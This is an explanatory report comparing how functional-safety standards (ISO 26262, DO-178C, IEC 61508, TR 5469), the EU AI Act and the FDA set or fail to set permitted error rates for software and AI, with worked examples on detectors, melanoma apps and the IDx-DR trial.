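ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, assigns hazards levels from A (the lowest) to D. Engineers grade each hazard for severity (S1 to S3), for exposure, which is how often cars are in a situation where the fault would be dangerous (E1 to E4), and for controllability, which is how easily the driver or someone else could prevent the harm (C1 to C3). They then add the three digits. A total of 7 means level A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D. A hazard with a lower total needs only ordinary quality management. If a car's steering turns by itself on a motorway, people may die (S3), motorway driving is common (E4) and few drivers could correct the fault in time (C3), so the steering needs level D.

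Level D has a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous hardware failures per hour. The target for levels B and C is 10⁻⁷, and level A has no target.

Removing the driver can raise the required level. A potentially fatal fault in a common situation needs only level B if almost every driver could deal with it (3 + 4 + 1 = 8). In a driverless car nobody can take over, so the same fault needs level D unless other road users can get out of the way.

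Aviation regulators limit how often each "failure condition", such as the loss of all flight controls, may occur. The limit for large aircraft is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour if the result would be catastrophic, which usually means losing the aircraft. That is one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

European guidance on the rule explains how regulators arrived at this figure. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of those accidents, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed, arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share of the total, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. Like the French GAMAB rule, this limit is therefore based on a comparison with existing systems. It also varies with the stakes, and US guidance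 accepts 10⁻⁶ for the smallest single-engine planes.

Software has a separate scale. Aviation authorities approve software mainly under a document called DO-178C, which assigns it one of five levels based on the worst effect of a failure.

| Worst effect of the failure | Limit per flight hour (large aircraft) | Software level | Objectives for developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 |
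| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 |
| Minor | 10⁻³ | D | 26 |
| No effect on safety | none | E | 0 |

The objectives concern how developers plan, write, check and test the software. At level C, their tests must run every statement in the program. At level B, they must also test every outcome of every decision, and at level A they must show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. No objective sets a failure rate. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) notes that the aviation guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities for software.

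### Why the numbers do not cover software

"SIL 3 software" usually means software whose developers followed the process that IEC 61508 lays down for SIL 3. People often think it means software that has been measured to fail less than once in 1,000 demands. Engineers calculate failure rates for random hardware faults, such as a worn relay or a broken sensor. Nobody knows when a particular relay will fail, but a manufacturer can observe thousands and work out how many fail per million hours.

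*Systematic Capability for Elements* (Reeve, 2014) gives the example of a position sensor that develops 2.1 dangerous faults per million hours that its own diagnostics miss. If the operator tests the sensor once a year, such a fault stays hidden for half a year on average, or 4,380 hours. The chance that the sensor is broken when someone needs it is then about 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ × 4,380 = 0.0092. The data sheet gives 0.0094, which is within SIL 2.

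Even for hardware, engineers check both the failure rate and the share of all failures that are either harmless or caught by the device's own diagnostics. For this sensor the share is 74%. Under O'Sullivan's table for devices with too little field experience, a sensor with that share and no back-up qualifies only for SIL 1.

Software faults are systematic. A programmer makes a mistake or a specification leaves out a case, and every copy of the program then fails whenever the triggering conditions arise. The faulty update to a whole fleet of driverless taxis, described in the previous section, would be a systematic failure. Reeve, a safety consultant, says engineers cannot quantify such failures because they cannot easily predict the events that lead to them. Manufacturers instead state a "systematic capability" from 1 to 4, a rating of confidence that they have avoided or controlled design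 mistakes well enough for the corresponding SIL.

A higher SIL requires more thorough work. For example, IEC 61508 makes no recommendation for or against combining static, dynamic and failure analysis when validating a SIL 1 system, but recommends it from SIL 2 upwards, with increasing thoroughness. Project management is mandatory at every level, but at SIL 4 it must be highly effective, which includes having people independent of the designers validate the system.

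There are good reasons to regulate the process. Software does not wear out, so developers can learn little about a new version from old failure records. A program that worked for years in one plant may fail in another with different inputs. At the strictest levels, developers could not test for long enough to demonstrate the required rate.

Critics reply that software failures do have a probability. In a 1993 paper on very high dependability, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that a program may respond to each input in a fixed way, but nobody can predict which inputs will arrive or which of them will trigger a fault. Pai uses the same idea for neural networks:

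probability of failure = sum of the probabilities of all inputs on which the program is wrong.

If a program gives the wrong answer on 3 of a million possible inputs, and all million are equally likely, it fails on average 3 times per million uses. This rate changes if the mix of inputs changes, just as a relay's failure rate changes if it is moved to a hotter room.

Critics also doubt that a stricter process improves software reliability by the implied amount. The permitted hardware failure rate is 100 times lower for a catastrophic failure than for a hazardous one, while software level A adds two objectives to level B and requires an independent reviewer for more of the checks. There is little published evidence that these extra requirements make software 100 times as reliable. In 2007, a committee of the US National Academies concluded that developers should provide direct evidence that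 their software is dependable, because following a prescribed process does not establish that it is.

The critics seem right about modest levels. A company can check whether software fails less than once in 100 demands by running a few thousand realistic tests, and it has little excuse for not doing so. At SIL 4, a strict process may be the best available substitute for measurement, though a poor one. IEC 61508 itself allows some statistical evidence. According to Reeve's slides, manufacturers may justify a component by its record in use, and the standard recommends statistical testing of systems at SIL 3 and SIL 4.

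### A detector that misses 1 case in 100

A neural network has systematic faults too, because after training it normally gives the same answer every time it receives the same image. But its developers did not write the rules it follows, so they cannot find and correct a wrong rule as they would in ordinary code. They usually have a measured error rate instead.

Suppose the fuel depot's automatic shut-off relies on a camera and a neural network that misses 1 in 100 tanks about to overflow. A sensitivity of 99% would be excellent in many uses of AI, but it reaches only SIL 1, the lowest level. The expected rate of fatal accidents would be 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 5 × 10⁻⁴ a year, 50 times the tolerable rate. To meet the limit, the network could miss at most 1 case in 5,000, and that leaves no allowance for a broken camera or a jammed valve. The Copenhagen model, which missed 15% of cardiac arrests,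 would not reach SIL 1.

Strictly speaking, the network would not qualify for SIL 1 either, because its developers also need evidence about how they built it. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a British engineering institution, explains that the methods for building AI differ greatly from those that safety standards recommend. The guidance found no general agreement on what would count as sufficient assurance instead.

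### From video frames to hours

An error rate per image is particularly hard to convert into a rate per hour. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour. If a car's detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of the frames that show one, it will miss about 1,080 times in an hour when someone is always in view. Most of these misses do not matter, because the car may recognize the person a thirtieth of a second later.

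A detector that misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames could miss anywhere from 1 pedestrian in 10²⁴ to 1 in 100, depending on whether its errors are independent. Suppose the car has 12 frames in which to spot a pedestrian. If the errors in those frames are independent, it misses her in all 12 with a probability of 0.01¹², or 10⁻²⁴. If the detector recognizes each person either in every frame or in none, it misses 1 pedestrian in 100. Errors are unlikely to be independent because successive frames show almost the same scene. If the detector fails to recognize a woman carrying a mattress in one frame, it will probably fail in the next one as well.

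A small group of difficult cases can determine whether a system meets its permitted failure rate. Suppose 1 pedestrian in 1,000 is someone the detector fails to recognize in every frame. These people add only a tenth of a percentage point to the error rate per frame, but the car will miss at least 1 pedestrian in 1,000 however many frames it records. If it has to brake for a pedestrian once every ten hours, it will have at least 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour, ten times the limit for SIL 1. Developers therefore need to measure misses per encounter and multiply by the number of encounters per hour.

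Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, encountered this problem in a study of a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. A neural network examines 12 camera images, and the system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six. The safety analysis allows the system to miss a sign at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ times per taxi operation, which happens to match the figure for the depot's shut-off.

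The system fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more images. If *p* is the chance of a miss in each image and the images are independent, the probability of failure is

Σ C(12, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, for *i* from 7 to 12,

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. The result reaches the limit when *p* is about 0.124. Pai chooses a stricter requirement of 0.1, which gives a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A network that misses 1 image in 10 could therefore be part of a system that misses fewer than 1 sign in 5,000.

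Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent. He argues that engineers may still assume independence when they set the requirement, but not when they check whether the finished system meets it. That is reasonable if they treat the limit of 0.1 per image as a design target. But he also says that his requirements meet the safety objective "by construction", which is true only if errors are independent. If glare or dirt made 1 sign in 500 unreadable in every image, the network could easily stay below 0.1 per image while the system missed signs at ten times the permitted rate. Only tests on whole sequences of images would reveal this.

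The safety analysis rates a missing warning as a minor failure, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour for all causes together. The limit is this loose because pilots look for the signs themselves and the system only supports the pilots. An aircraft that taxied without a pilot would need a much more reliable detector.

### Conventional safeguards around AI

In January 2024, ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report gives non-binding guidance and sets no permitted error rates. It notes that established functional safety standards did not deal with AI and that some prohibited it.

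The report classifies each use of AI by how directly it affects safety:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, where it can make decisions automatically |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but without automatic decisions, for example in diagnostics |
| B1 | A tool for developing the safety system, where the resulting function can make decisions automatically |
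| B2 | A tool for developing the safety system, where the resulting function cannot make decisions automatically |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it |

It also sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology entirely under existing safety standards. For Class II, those standards cover only part of the work, but additional methods can cover the rest. For Class III, no known methods would reduce the risk enough. A single product can contain more than one class. The ordinary code that runs a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

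At levels A1 to C, the report has no solution for Class III technology, and any system that learns must stop learning before people start using it. At level D, engineers may use any class, even a system that keeps learning, because an AI failure cannot disable the safety function. This gives designers a strong reason to keep the AI outside the safety function and protect people with something simpler.

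A factory can do this with an AI-controlled robot arm by installing a conventional light barrier that cuts the power when a person comes too close, whatever the AI commands. The factory then has to show that the barrier and the power switch meet the required SIL, which engineers know how to do.

The AI's error rate can still matter, because it affects how often the safeguard has to act. Suppose the fuel depot lets an AI system control its deliveries, and without the shut-off the tank would overfill 5 times a year instead of 0.5. The permitted failure probability of the shut-off falls from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻⁵, and the depot needs SIL 4. If the AI instead makes overfills ten times rarer than they were under the old system, SIL 2 is enough. TR 5469 assigns level C to an AI system that changes how often a safeguard has to act.

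*Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) summarizes three designs from a draft of the report. A non-AI back-up can take over when a monitor detects danger, even if the back-up can only switch the machine off. A supervisor can restrict the AI to actions that engineers know to be safe. If neither is possible, several AI components can vote on the answer. In its guidance, the IET expects many systems to need a layer of fixed rules that keeps the AI within safe limits.

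Each design has weaknesses. A monitor may miss a problem because neural networks can be confidently wrong. If a supervisor's limits are too tight, the AI does little more than follow them, and the operator loses the benefit of using it. Switching off works for a robot arm but not for an aircraft in flight, and the Cruise taxi described earlier worsened a pedestrian's injuries while trying to pull over. A light barrier can detect a person in a factory, but on a busy street, telling a pedestrian from a lamp post may itself require AI.

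Voting helps only if the components make different mistakes. Suppose three detectors each miss 1 case in 100, and an alarm from any of them stops the machine. If their errors were independent, all three would miss only 1 case in a million. But if all three miss the same 3 cases in 1,000, for instance because their developers used the same training data, the combined system still misses about a third as many cases as a single detector. TR 5469 suggests using different teams, training data, labelling rules and sensors. Reeve explains that even for conventional equipment, IEC 61508 allows a combination of sufficiently independent components to raise their systematic capability by one level at most, however many there are.

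A human supervisor is not always a good safeguard either. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who does not know there is black ice on the road, cannot understand why the automated car is going so slowly, and takes over.

If the AI has to be part of the safety function, testing is harder than for ordinary software, where developers can add a protective measure for one hazard and test it separately. Training examples added to address one hazard can change how a neural network handles another. TR 5469 therefore says developers should check that the test data cover every hazardous scenario they have identified, with enough variation in each. It also suggests including more examples of rare but severe events than occur in reality, in proportion to the risk. Developers must then correct for the extra cases to find the error rate in actual use.

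### Standards in preparation

ISO and IEC are turning the report into a set of requirements, TS 22440. Part 1 covers AI within safety functions, non-AI safeguards around AI, and AI tools that help develop safety functions, according to DIN's German listing, *Artificial intelligence*. In 2024, the IET expected TS 22440 to be published in 2026. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

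Carmakers have had a more specific document, ISO/PAS 8800, since December 2024. *ISO/PAS 8800道路车辆安全与人工智能认证* (天天值得买, 2026), a post on the Chinese portal Sina, summarizes its scope as random hardware failures, systematic failures and functional insufficiencies of AI components. A functional insufficiency means that a system works as designed but not well enough, as when a pedestrian detector with no defect in its chips or code misses a woman with a mattress. ISO 26262 does not adequately cover such a case because it concentrates on malfunctions.

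A newer project led by Chinese and American experts aims to add numbers. Li Bo, a researcher at a Chinese institute for automotive standards, said that automated driving may fail at most once in 10,000 operating hours, and that engineers must divide this allowance among the AI subsystems, as *China Radio International* reported in *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026). How strict this limit is depends on what counts as a failure, which the experts still have to define. If he meant only dangerous failures, 10⁻⁴ per hour would be ten times the highest rate that even SIL 1 allows. If he meant all failures, and 1 in 1,000 killed someone, the limit would match the EU's indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour.

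Pai expects aviation regulators to require that a machine-learning component be developed as strictly as its software level demands and have a failure probability that fits the aircraft's safety objectives. The second requirement would be a significant change, because engineers normally leave software errors out when they divide a permitted failure rate among an aircraft's parts. Pai counts the neural network's errors alongside hardware faults. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has been drafting guidance on machine learning in aircraft, but had not published it when Pai wrote his paper in 2025.

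## The EU AI Act: risk tiers without numbers

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose AI systems are "high-risk", but none of them specifies an error rate. By contrast, an engineer who knows that a shut-off valve needs SIL 3 can look up how often it may fail.

The 2024 Act bans a few uses of AI, imposes strict duties on high-risk systems, requires disclosure of AI use in some other cases, and leaves the rest largely unregulated. General-purpose models have separate rules that depend on their capabilities. As Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out, only the high-risk tier has a direct accuracy requirement. That requirement is worded the same for all systems in the tier, from software that ranks job applicants to software that detects cardiac arrests in emergency calls.

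### How a system becomes high-risk

A system can be classed as high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists the uses, in areas such as biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement, border control and essential services. The list includes systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, so it would cover the Copenhagen model.

A provider may argue that a listed system poses no significant risk of harm and is therefore not high-risk. Software that only separates job applicants' CVs from their cover letters might qualify. The provider must document this assessment before releasing the system, enter the system in an EU database, and show authorities the assessment if they ask.

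Under the product route, AI is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an independent assessment of the product. An app that detects melanoma would probably be high-risk as a medical device.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* narrowed the term "safety component" in July 2026. A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger people or property. In a lift, software that stops the doors from closing on a passenger is a safety component, but software that predicts where the lift should wait is one only if its failure could hurt someone.

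Some dangerous products are outside most of the Act because they have their own laws. Cars and aircraft were outside from the start, so driverless cars follow the approval rules described earlier. The 2026 regulation added machinery to this group, so the factory robot in the previous section no longer has to meet the Act's accuracy requirement directly. The European Commission must instead write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

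Both routes depend heavily on the intended purpose that the provider states. A text classifier sold for sorting photo captions is not high-risk, but the same classifier is high-risk if the provider sells it to an ambulance service for classifying transcripts of emergency calls. The European Commission has issued draft guidelines on classifying systems, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026).

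### What providers must do about errors

Article 9 of the Act requires a risk management system in which the provider identifies risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and reduces them as far as technically feasible. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and overall. The provider must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it defined beforehand and that suit the system's intended purpose.

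Such a threshold might be that the system misses at most 10% of cardiac arrests. Setting it in advance prevents a company from looking at its test results and choosing a limit that its system already meets. But a company that expects its system to miss 30% of cardiac arrests can set the threshold at 30%. It would have to defend that figure as appropriate, and the Act gives the authorities no figure to compare it with.

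Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, so a hospital or employer can read them before using the system.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues quote the European Commission's explanation that "accuracy" here means the system's capability to perform the task for which its developers designed it. It does not mean the share of correct answers, which reveals little about a detector of rare conditions. The definition is sensible for that reason, but it also leaves the provider free to choose among dozens of metrics.

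Under Annex IV, the technical documentation that a provider keeps for the authorities must list and justify the provider's metrics and state the accuracy it expects, both overall and for the specific groups on whom it intends the system to be used. A company whose face-recognition software works worse on Black people therefore has to state that in the documentation. Other provisions require the company to look for bias and reduce it, but neither they nor Annex IV sets a maximum difference in accuracy between groups.

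### When the duties apply

None of these duties applies yet. They were originally due to apply in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and in August 2027 for products. The European Parliament and Council postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, mainly because the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their supervisory authorities.

If a provider lawfully sells a single unit before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. This exemption may matter less for AI than for lifts because companies update software often, but that depends largely on which updates count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

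The European Commission may also limit how Articles 9 to 15 apply to medical devices and other products where existing product law already gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases.

### Looking for the number in the standards

EU product laws usually state a goal and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests from standards bodies. For the AI Act, these bodies are CEN and CENELEC. Companies do not have to use the standards, but they have a strong incentive to. As the Commission explains in its request to the two bodies, a system that conforms to a published harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 that the standard covers. If the Act has no error limits, the standards are the obvious place to look for them.

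CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. The first standard to appear was EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as setting requirements for a provider's quality management system, which concerns how a company organizes its work. The standard took legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The other standards were still in development that month.

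Of the drafts, prEN 18228, published as CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), comes closest to setting an error limit. It requires providers to "establish objective criteria for risk acceptability" but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Providers would follow one process to set criteria for individual residual risks and another for the overall residual risk. An annex covers fundamental rights, where a company can't rely on injury statistics.

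Suppose one maker of emergency-call software allows its system to cause at most one additional missed cardiac arrest per 100,000 calls, and a competitor allows one per 10,000. Both criteria are objective in that an auditor could check whether the system meets them. Each company would be expected to support its criterion with evidence, but the draft contains no figure that would show the second criterion to be too lenient.

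The committee completed this draft in May 2026. In Germany, the public could comment from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). Objections might not change the first edition, because CEN and CENELEC decided in 2025 that, to save time, an AI standard could skip the final vote if the consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the committee would then address the comments in the next version.

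The accuracy standard is further behind. At the start of 2026, the plan was to cover accuracy in Part 2 of a series called the AI trustworthiness framework. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an official Luxembourg list, showed three parts on logging, transparency and human oversight, but none on accuracy. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* still lists Part 2 under its old title, "Accuracy and robustness", but the summary underneath is about transparency.

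Accuracy now has its own part of the standard, prEN 18229-4. DIN lists a project start date of 4 August 2026 and no draft. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the document as applying to all sectors and containing requirements and guidance on accuracy. A standard that covers both credit scoring and cancer detection is unlikely to set a maximum miss rate for either.

The accuracy standard may also come too late to help providers when the first high-risk duties apply in December 2027. The quality management standard took about a year to get from public consultation to legal effect. At that pace, the accuracy standard would have to be out for consultation by about the end of 2026. Providers can still comply without it, but they would have to justify their accuracy level on their own.

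Article 15 also requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues write that it is uncertain whether anyone is developing these. They expect the standards to help providers with procedure but leave providers to make the hard choices.

### Four choices that decide how many errors are allowed

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four such choices for the provider: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them, and what threshold to accept. Their example is melanoma detection. To illustrate how much the choices matter with invented figures, suppose two companies each test an app on 10,000 moles, of which 100 are melanomas.

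| | App A | App B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 80% |
| Specificity | 80% | 95% |
| Melanomas missed | 5 | 20 |
| False alarms | 1,980 | 495 |
| Overall accuracy | about 80% | about 95% |
| Balanced accuracy | 87.5% | 87.5% |

App B misses four times as many cancers as App A, but its overall accuracy is much higher. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is often used instead when a disease is rare, and the two apps score the same on it. A company could reasonably justify choosing any of these metrics.

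Balancing several metrics is harder than it looks. A popular method is the F-score, which combines sensitivity with precision, the share of alarms that are right:

F = (1 + *β*²) × precision × sensitivity / (*β*² × precision + sensitivity).

The company chooses *β*, and a higher value gives more weight to sensitivity. A *β* of 2 is usually described as treating sensitivity as twice as important as precision. At that setting, App A scores 0.19 and App B scores 0.41, because App A's precision is only 4.6%, against 13.9% for App B. App A scores higher only when *β* exceeds about 8.6. An inspector who read that the company had "prioritized sensitivity" would probably not guess that the score could still favor App B.

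Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that reporting each metric separately makes such choices easier to see. The company still has to balance the metrics against each other, because it needs a threshold for each and can be stricter about one than another.

The measured miss rate also depends on the test data. Suppose App A finds 96% of melanomas on light skin and 76% on dark skin. If 5% of the melanomas in the test are on dark skin, its overall sensitivity is 95%. In a clinic where 20% of melanomas are on dark skin, sensitivity falls to 92%, and the app misses 8 cancers in 100 instead of 5. The company might not notice the difference, because a test with 100 melanomas would include only five on dark skin.

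Annex IV requires accuracy figures for relevant groups, but the company has to identify those groups and find enough cases from each. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that a test set can be balanced by sex and by ethnicity and still contain too few Black women. Photos from different cameras may cause similar problems. If a patient has several photos, the company should also put all of them in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise the test partly measures how well the app handles patients it was trained on.

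The acceptance threshold depends on what the app is for. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe a hospital where dermatologists examine high-risk patients every year, while everyone else sees a specialist only if a general practitioner notices something suspicious. An app that replaces the dermatologist's check-up should perform better than dermatologists, but one that only adds to ordinary visits to a general practitioner may not need to be as good.

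Suppose the first company intends App A to replace the yearly check-up and requires a sensitivity of at least 95%. The second intends App B as an extra check for the general population and requires at least 80%, because the app would still find some cancers that nobody was looking for, and a higher sensitivity would fill the clinics with more false alarms. Both companies have defined their thresholds in advance, justified their metrics and declared the results. Both could plausibly comply with Article 15, even though App A could miss up to 1 melanoma in 20 and App B up to 1 in 5.

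The second company would still have to account for people who might not see a doctor after getting an all-clear from App B, because the draft risk management standard would require the company's criteria to cover such reasonably foreseeable misuse. An independent assessor would also examine the app under medical device law and might reject the company's reasoning, but would have no figure from the AI Act to cite.

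The open wording still constrains providers somewhat, because the Act calls for them to keep up with the generally acknowledged state of the art. The draft standard defines this as currently accepted good practice, which need not include the latest research. A company whose app had both lower sensitivity and lower specificity than its competitors' would struggle to call that level appropriate. App B avoids this objection because it raises fewer false alarms than App A.

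### Whether the Act should set limits

Supporters of the open wording argue that high-risk uses differ too much for a common limit. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that uniform thresholds cannot work, and they are right about a single figure for the whole tier. Missing 5% of cases might be excellent for software that looks for benefit fraud but unacceptable for software that stops a lift door from crushing someone. A figure in the Act would also be hard to update as the technology improved. Neither argument shows that a regulator could not set a limit for one particular use.

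They also argue that the choice of threshold is a value judgement, which no technical committee can settle by measurement. This is true, but it is a poor reason to leave the choice to the provider. A company that earns money from releasing the app has a conflict of interest when it decides how many missed cancers are acceptable in return for fewer false alarms.

The European Commission's draft of the Act proposed that providers reduce risks "as far as possible". In a 2023 paper, Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino argued that this was unworkable, especially if read narrowly, because a provider can nearly always reduce a risk a little further with more money or effort. They preferred the European Parliament's version, under which the residual risk had to be "reasonably judged" acceptable. Providers could then weigh the likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of preventing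 it, as courts do in negligence cases. ALARP involves a similar comparison, but it favours safety by requiring a precaution unless the burden is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

They did not want companies to make that judgement alone, so their paper calls for detailed guidance or involvement from regulators and a real say for the people affected. The final Act replaced "as far as possible" with "technically feasible" and dropped the word "reasonably". It does not say who judges whether the residual risk is acceptable, but the draft standard assigns that task to the provider.

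A reasonableness test would be an improvement, since a court could at least ask what a sensible company would have done. But it would not quickly produce consistent error rates. British courts worked out what is reasonably practicable from decades of workplace accidents, and no court has yet ruled on what accuracy is appropriate under the AI Act.

Critics of the open wording are more worried about who checks the provider's choices. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently require an independent assessment. Companies that sell software for credit scoring, marking exams or classifying emergency calls assess themselves. National authorities can investigate later and impose fines of up to €15 million, or 3% of worldwide turnover for larger companies if that is more. But to challenge an accuracy level, they would have to reconstruct all four choices from the provider's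 documents. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that outsiders will always have the access and resources to do this. They fear that companies will settle for superficial tests that compare models with one another but provide little information about harm in actual use.

Moving the decision to standards committees would not fully answer the critics, because the public can see little of how those committees work. In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness in the drafting of AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

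Some researchers want public authorities to set the permitted probability of failure. A smaller step would be to standardize the metrics. At present each provider chooses which metrics to declare, so the figures for two competing apps may not be comparable. If every melanoma app had to declare its sensitivity and specificity on the same set of test images, a hospital could see, for example, that App B misses four times as many cancers as App A but raises fewer false alarms. The hospital could then decide whether the fewer false alarms justified the additional missed cancers.

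### An EU rule that does fix error rates

The EU has set error limits for one of its own systems, the Entry/Exit System, which stores fingerprints and facial images of travellers from outside the EU who come for short stays. In Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329, the European Commission specified how accurate the biometric matching must be. The specifications cover both matching a traveller to someone else's record and failing to recognize a traveller who is already registered.

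The European Commission limited both types of error, which settled how to balance them, a choice Article 15 leaves to providers. It also chose the metrics and acceptance thresholds, so a supplier has far less room to present a weak system as an accurate one.

Setting numeric error limits was easier for the Entry/Exit System than it would be for most high-risk AI. The system has a narrow task and a single public operator, and the European Commission was specifying it for the EU's own borders, whereas the AI Act regulates thousands of other organizations' products. The Commission still had to make a value judgement, because stricter limits on false matches tend to leave more people unrecognized.

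Some uses in Annex III are narrow enough for the same treatment. Ambulance services across Europe need emergency-call software to do much the same job, and the Copenhagen study shows that researchers can measure both its misses and its false alarms. A regulator could set a minimum sensitivity and a maximum false alarm rate for detecting cardiac arrests without deciding anything about software that ranks job applicants.

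## FDA device classes: thresholds set product by product

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices, including software, into three classes by risk. Like the AI Act's tiers, these classes don't set error rates. But FDA staff review most AI devices before they go on sale, and can reject a threshold they consider too low. The class determines what evidence a company must bring to that review. The company and the agency then settle the threshold for each product.

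### Classes and routes to market

The FDA has defined about 1,700 generic types of device and assigned each to a class, according to its *Classify Your Medical Device*. The requirements below come from the FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* and *Regulatory Controls*.

| Class | Risk | Requirements | Usual route to market |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Lowest | General controls, such as registration, good manufacturing practice and reports of harm | Often no review; 510(k) for some |
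| II | Moderate | General controls, plus special controls written for that type of device | 510(k), or De Novo for the first of its kind |
| III | Highest, including implants and devices that sustain life | General controls and premarket approval | Premarket approval |

In a 510(k), named after a section of the law, the company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The FDA compares their intended use, their technology and, where necessary, their test results. An elastic bandage normally needs no 510(k).

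A new type of device has no predicate and starts in Class III automatically, however harmless it is. If its risk is low or moderate, the company can make a De Novo request to have it placed in Class I or II. Premarket approval is the most demanding route and always requires clinical evidence, which only some 510(k)s and De Novo requests need.

By June 2026 the FDA had authorized about 1,450 AI devices, most through the 510(k) pathway, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Hospital administration software and general wellness apps don't count as devices, so they need no FDA review.

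The FDA can include performance standards in the special controls for a type of device, so it could require a minimum sensitivity. For software that diagnoses eye disease from photographs of the retina, it requires companies to measure sensitivity, specificity, and the shares of positive and negative results that are correct, but it sets no minimum for any of them. Companies must give a confidence interval for each figure and summarize the results in the labeling. A clinic can therefore compare two products on the same measures, which the AI Act does not guarantee.

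### What the IDx-DR trial tested

The first product of this type was IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that blinds more than 24,000 Americans each year. Clinic staff take two photographs of each eye, and the software reports whether the patient has more than mild disease and should see an eye specialist. No doctor has to interpret the images. In April 2018 the FDA authorized it through De Novo as a Class II device, the first autonomous AI diagnostic system it had allowed in any field of medicine.

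In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018), Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues tested the system at 10 primary care sites, enrolling 900 people with diabetes who had never been diagnosed with retinopathy. Staff who had never photographed an eye operated the system after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took more detailed images of the same people, and a specialist reading center in Wisconsin graded those images to establish who had the disease.

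Michael Abràmoff founded the company that makes IDx-DR, and the company paid for the study, according to the University of Iowa's *FDA’s first clearance of AI for autonomous detection of diabetic retinopathy* (2018). An outside firm locked the software and kept the results from the company until the data were final.

The system found 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. The study's main figures differ slightly from these raw proportions because they come from a statistical model. For specificity, the model corrects for the extra high-risk patients recruited to get enough cases.

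| | Level the trial had to rule out | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Below 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | Below 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

Abràmoff and colleagues defined success in the IDx-DR trial as ruling out sensitivity below 75% and specificity below 77.5%, the two null hypotheses. They used the alternative hypotheses, 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity, to calculate how many participants they needed. The trial did not test whether sensitivity exceeds 85%, although people often cite it as proof of that.

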